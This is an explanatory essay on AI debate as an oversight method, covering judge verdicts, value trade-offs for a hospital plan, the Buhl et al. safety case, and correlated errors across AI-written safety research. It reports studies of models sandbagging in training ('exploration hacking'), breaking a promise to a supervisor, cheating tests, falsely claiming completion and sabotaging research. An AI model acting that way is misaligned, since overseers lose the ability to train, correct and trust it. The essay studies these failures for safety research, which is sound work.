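The remedy also depends on which questions the 1% refers to. If it is 1% of the questions people ordinarily answer, trained debaters could steer towards strange questions, which might all be among those people get wrong. Developers could instead define it over the questions on which debates end, which they can read from the transcripts. They would then have to assume that people are 99% reliable on those questions.

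In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answer. Irving replied that larger and more expert teams can sometimes give better answers, which would give a rough check. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. He conceded that this option "isn't amazing". It sets the safety margin near the largest value that still allows useful work, which may be smaller than safety requires.

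The remedy works less well for disagreements about priorities than for disagreements about facts. A board member who underestimates winter admissions has made a mistake, but one who cares more about access than the others do may not have. If Bob overrules the second member, he replaces that member's priority with another. Irving and Askell would say that a value judgement is wrong if the person would change it after removing their biases and thinking for as long as they liked, but they expect that people would still disagree after doing so.

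### A verdict of "not settled"

An honest judge should be able to say when the stated values don't determine a winner. In 2018, Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully defends the admission. Alice could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and to rebut her, Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that no incomparable advantage of Alaska offsets. They warned that debate would be useless if this argument always worked. Developers would notice debaters who made it constantly, but might not notice debaters who failed to make it when they should.

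The reward can stay zero-sum with a "not settled" verdict if a win is worth 1, a loss −1, and "not settled" gives both debaters 0. But the extra verdict can lead a debater with a weak case to plead for "not settled" instead of arguing his side. Suppose Bob has a 30% chance of winning on the merits, which gives him an expected reward of −0.4. If he loses whenever the judge rejects his plea, pleading is better for him as long as the judge accepts it more than 60% of the time. If his chance of winning is only 10%, pleading is better as long as the judge accepts it more than 20% of the time.

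Judges must therefore be good at rejecting false pleas, and the test used by Pan and colleagues could help. Bob would have to name two sets of weights that the board's rules allow and that produce different winners. The judge would check that both sets obey the rules and calculate the winner under each. This works only if the debaters agree on each version's scores and the board's rules take the form of weights.

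Other payoffs would give the debaters a reason to cooperate against the judge. If both lost whenever a debate was inconclusive, neither would want to mention that the values conflict. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that such rewards can lead debaters to keep quiet about each other's faults. If both gained from a verdict of "not settled", they would argue for it every time.

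Training makes it harder to decide whether to allow a "not settled" verdict. In DeepMind's experiments, the proposer's reward is its share of the judge's votes. If "not settled" were worth half the full reward, a proposer whose plan had a 40% chance of winning would do better by making the plan impossible to rank, and it might learn to put a conflict of values into every weak plan.

Developers could instead leave such cases out of training. Liu and colleagues did something similar when two judges strongly disagreed about an answer. They gave it the average reward of the other attempts at the same question, so it had no effect on the model. This removed about 5% of answers and raised the benchmark score to 0.347, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge and 0.307 for a plain average of the two. But a plan that would have scored below average still gains from an average reward, so this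 would reduce the incentive to create conflicts without eliminating it.

Human judges may need encouragement to withhold a verdict. After a pilot round for *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) changed judges' payments to encourage abstaining. They also told judges that deciding when to abstain was a key part of the task.

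An unsettled question has to go back to people. Irving and Askell suggest that an AI facing such a question could choose an action that is reasonable under either view, or wait for people to deliberate further. They hope inaction is usually safe. For the health board, though, waiting favours one side, because the emergency department stays open and the queue for hip operations stays long.

### Whose values the judge represents

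Irving and Askell write mainly about the values of a single person, because that problem is already hard. But a hospital plan affects a whole region, and one person's ratings can be a poor guide to another's. Pan and colleagues examined 2,707 comparisons in which people had scored AI answers on three criteria and given an overall verdict. When the researchers applied the Pareto rule to a person's own scores, the result contradicted that person's verdict in 0.6% of cases. When they applied the same rule to the average scores of three other people, the figure was 28.8%.

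An AI judge with someone's background and opinions in its prompt may not represent that person either. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges and had it judge the same debates. It agreed with the person it was imitating 66.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% without those details. The debates were about factual claims, and the imitations judged them more accurately than the people did. If the debates had been about priorities, the imitations' disagreements with the people could not have been counted as improvements.

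*Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) describes two options for matters of taste. Developers could train one judge on a widely accepted preference, which may marginalise unusual tastes, or build several judges and let users choose. Letting users choose works for short stories but not for the hospital plan, because the region will get only one.

A panel could vote, but majority votes don't always produce a ranking. Suppose the board is choosing whether to keep the emergency department, merge it with a neighbouring one or close it. One member ranks the options keep, merge, close; another merge, close, keep; and a third close, keep, merge. By two votes to one, the board then prefers keeping to merging, merging to closing, and closing to keeping. The 2018 argument that a short debate finds the best holiday requires a judge who can rank the destinations. If this board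 judges the debate, Bob can answer any proposal with one that a majority prefers, so Alice loses whichever option she proposes.

Sophie Bridgers, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that people are by definition the source of information about human values, even if that information is hard to obtain. Bridgers suggests going beyond quick preference judgments to include deliberation, negotiation and expert judgment from people of diverse cultural backgrounds. AI systems could help people find common ground. A health board could do this work before any debate begins and publish the resulting vetoes and ranges of weights. Residents of the small town could then object to the rule itself, which they can't do if it exists only in a judge's habits.

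Finding the weights would take more than a few questions. Pan and colleagues tried to infer them from up to four of each person's past choices, and found weights that fit those choices for 78 of 80 people. But in 106 new cases that only the inferred weights could decide, the result contradicted the person's own verdict 16 times.

### Testing debate without a right answer

Researchers could add a critic to the test that Pan and colleagues ran. The judge could answer "not settled", and the instructions would either include a trade-off rule or omit it. A useful critic would make the judge name a winner less often when the rule was missing, but not when the rule decided the case. GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 44% of conflicts when it had no rule. With about 190 separate conflicts in each condition, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30%.

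Researchers could also use the method of Cao and colleagues to estimate each judge's weights before and after it reads debates. Debates that mainly change how the judge scores truthfulness or cost are supplying facts, while debates that mainly change the weights are persuading the judge about values. The researchers would then need to check whether the weights still move the same way when the stronger debater argues the other side.

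## What would show that a system trained by debate is aligned?

Even if a judge with a stated trade-off rule picked the better plan nearly every time, a developer would still have to show that the system trained on those verdicts is safe to use. One way to do this is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each premise. The one that Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched for debate rests on four premises:

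1. The system has become good at the debate game.
2. A system that plays the game well is honest in most cases.
3. Its honesty doesn't fall much after release.
4. The use can tolerate the errors that remain.

They use "honesty" to mean giving correct answers, whatever the motive. They don't think anyone could make this argument convincingly with current techniques, and they wrote the sketch partly to find out what evidence is missing.

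Their imagined system is slightly better than people at AI research and works inside the company that built it, where it could sabotage the research, for example by faking results. One copy advises the staff but can't run code. Another works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours, on a task that would take a person one to two weeks, and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The sketch leaves out value judgements, but factual questions, such as whether the hospital plan has enough beds, still make all four premises harder to support.

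### Learning to play well

Buhl and colleagues' argument depends on training reaching an equilibrium, in which neither debater could do better by changing strategy. Part of the evidence would be that the debaters have stopped improving, as the proposer and the critic did in DeepMind's maths runs. But debaters also stop improving when no small change to their strategy would help, even if a very different strategy would win more often.

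Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model tries. Suppose a plan's only fault is a conflict among three of its twelve chapters, and each critique compares three chapters picked at random. Ten critiques then have a 4.5% chance of including the right three. If the conflict involved only two chapters and each critique compared a random pair, the chance would be 14%. A capable critic would search better than this, perhaps by adding up shared resources first, but it has to try that approach at least once before training can reinforce it. The more ways requirements can interact, the more approaches the critic could fail to try.

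A model could also hold back deliberately, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, a critic might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to underperform on some tasks. The models resisted training meant to bring out their abilities in biosecurity and AI research, while still doing well on related tasks. Current frontier models sometimes reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they knew enough about their training, and did so more often when they picked up this information indirectly from their environment. Because the researchers built in the resistance, the fine-tuning experiment shows that exploration hacking is possible but not how often it would arise.

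Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up reward. One idea is to keep training the critic while the proposer stays fixed. If the proposer's reward barely falls, it probably wasn't holding back. Another is to draw many answers from a weaker, trusted model and keep the best, which sets a minimum that the stronger model should be able to reach. They don't know how to get a robust guarantee and call this a major gap.

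A useful study would test these checks on tasks with interacting requirements. Researchers could fine-tune a critic never to mention conflicts between chapters, then count how often each check exposes the critic on plans with two requirements and plans with twelve. A check that worked only on the smaller plans would not help much with the hospital.

### From winning to honesty

Debate is meant for questions that have no answer key, so Buhl and colleagues compare the system's answers with those of an imaginary procedure that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and asks a person, or a model imitating one, to rule on every branch. This procedure would be far too large to run, but they hypothesise that its answers would be correct. A debate follows a single branch and is supposed to reach the same answer. The developer has to show that it does, and that the full procedure's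 answers would be correct.

Debate can match the procedure only approximately, so the argument needs the procedure to have low sensitivity, meaning that small errors change its answer very little. Buhl and colleagues left a blank where the evidence for this would go. They note that prover-estimator debate gives no answer when a question fails this condition, which is safe but unhelpful. A plan that must pass all twelve requirements might often get no answer.

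The full procedure could also fail if a debater uses a word differently in different branches. The waiting-times chapter might count every bed as available, while the staffing chapter counts only beds with a nurse. A person who sees one branch at a time could approve both chapters, although the plan as a whole is false. Each extra requirement gives the proposer another place to shift a definition. Cross-examination penalizes such inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate doesn't. Buhl and colleagues hope a later protocol will combine the two.

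Even a game that rewards correct answers could produce a system that gives them only because they win. As long as the winning answer is always the correct one, nobody can tell this system from an honest one by its behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes the method more fully.

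In one test, researchers train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, an automated grader rewards one programming style and users prefer another. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. If each copy adopts the style it has learned the grader rewards, the model is following the grader rather than the users. Stating the preferences in the prompt works less well because a capable model may disbelieve them or recognise that it is being tested.

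The researchers first tried the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one the users and one the developer's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attribute mainly to weak training of that model.

They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run without safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more strongly. When the documents set two other parties against each other, the results changed much less. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. This time the documents set honesty against finishing the task, and the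 table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 24% | 40% |
| Late in training | 9% | 87% |

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader rewards honesty. That is encouraging for debate, since a model like this might be honest when it expects the judge to reward honesty, but its honesty would depend on that expectation. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports showed a similar pattern.

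The rise was smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets of programming tasks, and the run included neither debate nor safety training. Still, the study suggests that training to win can produce a system that follows its judge. Such a system will give correct answers where the judge can recognise them. On the hospital plan, it would write whatever the judge would accept, and that plan may be bad wherever it involves an interaction that the judge can't understand.

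Following the judge is nearly the opposite of exploration hacking, because a system that wants reward for its own sake has no reason to hold back in training. Such a system would support the premise about good play, but it would also tend to do well on safety tests, which makes a good score weaker evidence of honesty.

No one seems to have applied this method to a system trained by debate. Researchers could compare models trained with a critic, with a judge alone and with the real answers. One version of the documents would say that the judge rewards plans that disclose their weaknesses but the developer wants plans that hide them, and the other would say the reverse. With about 300 samples per condition, as Højmark and colleagues used, the study could detect a difference of roughly 16 percentage points between two models' responses to the documents. It would also need several training runs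 of each kind, because runs might differ by chance.

### Training that continues after release

If the debates stop after training, a system that behaved well only because a judge was watching might behave differently. Buhl and colleagues continue the debates after deployment. Every answer and action goes through a debate, and the developers regularly retrain the system on the verdicts, so it faces the same incentives in use as in training.

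The benefit depends on how much harm the system can do between updates. Let h be the most harm that one decision can do, k the number of decisions between updates, T the total number of decisions, and ε the share of decisions that debate gets wrong even after training. Leaving out constant factors, the sketch's limit on the total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned system, is

h × k × √T + h × ε × T.

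The √T term is the loss from adapting to new circumstances, which shrinks per decision over time. The ε term is the loss from mistakes that debate fails to correct, and more retraining on the same verdicts doesn't remove them. If h is 1, k is 10 and ε is 1%, the two terms are equal after a million decisions. After 100 million, the loss from uncorrected mistakes is ten times the loss from adapting. If a judge misses more conflicts on plans with more requirements, ε rises.

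Continued training also needs many similar decisions to learn from. A research assistant takes thousands of small steps, but a region adopts one hospital plan and may discover its fault in the first winter. Debates about single steps also may not expose a fault in the whole because, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge, steps can be harmless individually but harmful together.

The published debate-training experiments end with training, so they provide no evidence on this premise. A study could train a system on plans with up to six requirements, then switch to plans with twelve, or add a requirement absent from training, such as energy use. Researchers would measure how far the system's accuracy falls and how many rounds of retraining it needs to recover, with and without a critic.

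The developer might also not keep to the arrangement, so Buhl and colleagues suggest regular outside checks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises many alignment safety cases for justifying a system only after its developers have built it. In safety-critical industries, people use a safety case to manage hazards throughout a system's life. Continued training answers part of this criticism, but a developer would also have to revise the case whenever the system gained new abilities or uses.

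### Which uses can absorb errors

In the sketch, a use can tolerate errors if serious harm would require many wrong actions and the system can't take that many before the next reset. Buhl and colleagues treat each error as if the system had chosen it to do damage.

Suppose a run in the datacentre involves 1,000 actions, 1% of them are wrong, and sabotaging the research would take 30 wrong actions. If the errors are independent, a run has ten on average, and the chance of 30 or more is below one in a million. But 1% is an average over many runs. A hundred runs contain about 1,000 errors, enough for 33 runs to have 30 each if the errors are concentrated in some runs. A system that wanted to do harm would concentrate them this way, so the developer needs evidence about how errors are distributed across runs as well as how common they are.

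When requirements interact, fewer errors are enough to cause serious harm. If three chapters of the plan each claim a few too many beds, the hospital runs out, and one wrong line in a dosing procedure could kill a patient. The board could still use a debate-trained system to draft chapters that staff check and can reject, but letting the system carry out the plan would be a high-stakes use.

Buhl and colleagues have only early ideas for high-stakes uses. One is to run debates on many candidate actions before the system takes any, then use the verdicts to choose among them. This helps only if different candidates have different errors.

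We still need a count of how many wrong steps it takes to do serious damage. One team could try to make a plan fail with as few misleading statements as possible while another team tried to catch them. If the number needed fell as the teams added requirements, a developer could not take a limit on wrong steps measured on simple tasks and apply it to complex ones.

### Errors that many judgments share

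A developer might have the system check the paper from the datacentre in several debates and use it only if it passes them all. Suppose five debates each approve a false paper 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, only about one false paper in 3,000 passes all five. But if the same blind spot causes every wrong approval, one false paper in five passes. The check also rejects some sound papers. If each debate approves a sound paper 95% of the time and the errors are independent, 23% of sound papers fail.

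The same problem affects training. Independent mistakes by the judge add noise to the reward that tends to average out, but a mistake the judge makes every time keeps pushing the system in the same direction.

Bowkis and colleagues worry most about shared errors in research on AI safety itself. In their example, AI agents write ten papers, each giving evidence that the next system isn't scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own goals. Suppose a developer initially thinks the system is as likely to be scheming as not. A paper always reports that a safe system is safe, and wrongly reports that a scheming one is safe a third of the time. There is also a 10% chance that the papers rely on a false assumption about how such systems work, in which case they would all report "safe" even if the system were scheming.

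| Papers, all reporting "safe" | Chance that the system is scheming |
|---|---|
| 10 with independent errors | 1 in 59,000 |
| 10 that share the assumption | 1 in 11 |
| 100 that share the assumption | 1 in 11 |
| 10 that share it and 1 that doesn't | 1 in 31 |

Ninety more papers of the same kind barely reduce the risk, while one paper with a different basis cuts it by nearly two thirds. The overall conclusion can be badly overconfident even if no individual paper contains a mistake in its data or reasoning.

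Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to be more correlated across AI research papers than across human ones, because AI agents may share weights, training data and a reward model. The agents can also produce far more papers, with more hidden connections among them. Comparing papers in pairs misses some of these connections. For example, suppose three papers are each wrong half the time, the errors in any two are independent, and the number of wrong papers is always odd. All three are then wrong a quarter of the time, twice as often as if all three errors were independent.

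They argue that existing debate protocols don't handle this well, because debate breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, while a safety assessment has to combine uncertain, connected pieces of evidence. If the critic points out the shared assumption, the judge has to decide how far it weakens all ten papers. If the critic misses it, the proposer can only claim in general that the papers share no serious flaw, which is as hard to judge as a claim that the hospital plan's chapters work together.

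Errors in today's AI systems are often easy to find. Bowkis and colleagues report that, on impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Automated research also works on problems with a clear measure of success, and *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten such problems. But the paper warns that its results may not extend to open-ended work that is hard to supervise, and it didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

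Bowkis and colleagues propose several studies on shared errors. Researchers could test whether agents can predict sets of related events, which requires estimating how the events depend on each other. They could also have one team hide errors in a collection of papers and another look for them with AI help. To know the right answers, they could use completed research too recent for the model to have seen, or questions that only experts can judge. None of these studies yet tests whether a trained critic would find a shared assumption, but the hidden-error study would if it included a debate.

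### Resolution's programme

Irving and members of the institute's alignment team founded Resolution, first called Sequent, in 2026 with Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. They hope to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes the funding, $52 million of which depends on hiring and computing needs.

Resolution's founders are making several research bets at once because they don't think any one of them is highly likely to succeed. One bet is to prove that a training method such as debate would reduce the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level, given enough training and data. Resolution's researchers would prove this under assumptions about training, not for neural networks themselves, and then try to make real training match those assumptions as closely as possible.

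This work is most relevant to whether the debaters learn to play well. The founders say a method like debate is useless if training can't reach its safe equilibria in practice, so they want to combine game theory with learning theory to predict where training ends up. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving suggested saving perhaps 1,000 versions of a small model as its training branches in different directions. Researchers could then see which early choices lead to good or bad behaviour, and look for warning signs before a branch. He gave no results from this proposal.

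Resolution also plans to automate much of its work. Irving thinks AI systems can speed up theory sooner than they can speed up experiments, because people can check a proof. Bowkis and colleagues' worries still apply to choosing which theorems matter. The founders say they aren't confident that automation will work in time, and they caution that a proof about a simplified model can't give full confidence in a real system.

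Irving said success would mean showing, in theory or in a small experiment, that a known obstacle makes one training algorithm fail but not another. AI companies could then try the better algorithm on their own systems. He said one or a few such results could justify the whole organisation.

Irving also counts finding an obstacle as a success. A convincing proof that a method fails could show developers that they need more data, a slower algorithm or a pause. Complexity theorists celebrate such results, including the three known barriers to settling whether P equals NP. The founding statement said the organisation "might need to yell" if it found only obstacles, but Irving now wants to publish obstacles throughout. By this standard, the organisation would fail if it produced neither a method that works nor a clear reason why the methods don't. The founding statement says that every bet could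 fail, but gives no error rate or deadline that outsiders could use to decide whether one has.

### What debate would contribute

Irving describes the plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as a mix of character training, scalable oversight and monitoring. Character training is meant to give a model good general behaviour. Anthropic mostly explains values and adds a few firm rules, while OpenAI uses more rules and puts more weight on deferring to people. Monitoring means watching what models do, and sometimes their internal workings, to catch bad behaviour.

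In this mixture of methods, debate would supply a reward people can trust on work they can't check themselves. In a forum summary of the safety case, UK AISI says debate could solve this part of the problem if researchers also had exploration guarantees, a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human judgments. Continued training would extend the result to uses that tolerate errors. Character training would have to cover situations where the system expects no judge. Monitoring would have to catch rare, serious actions before they do harm, and none of these methods would fix a faulty request.

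Buhl and colleagues say that several imperfect arguments can make a decent safety case if they are independent. If debate, character training and monitoring each had a 20% chance of failing, and their failures were independent, the chance of all three failing together would be less than 1%. If 5 of those 20 percentage points came from a cause common to all three, that chance would rise to about 5.4%.

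Debate, character training and monitoring could plausibly fail for the same reason if the same generation of models judges the debates, helps to produce the character training data and reads the monitoring logs. Resolution's founders plan to have models check their work against a model from another family. That would remove flaws specific to one model, but models trained on much of the same text and by similar methods may still share other flaws.
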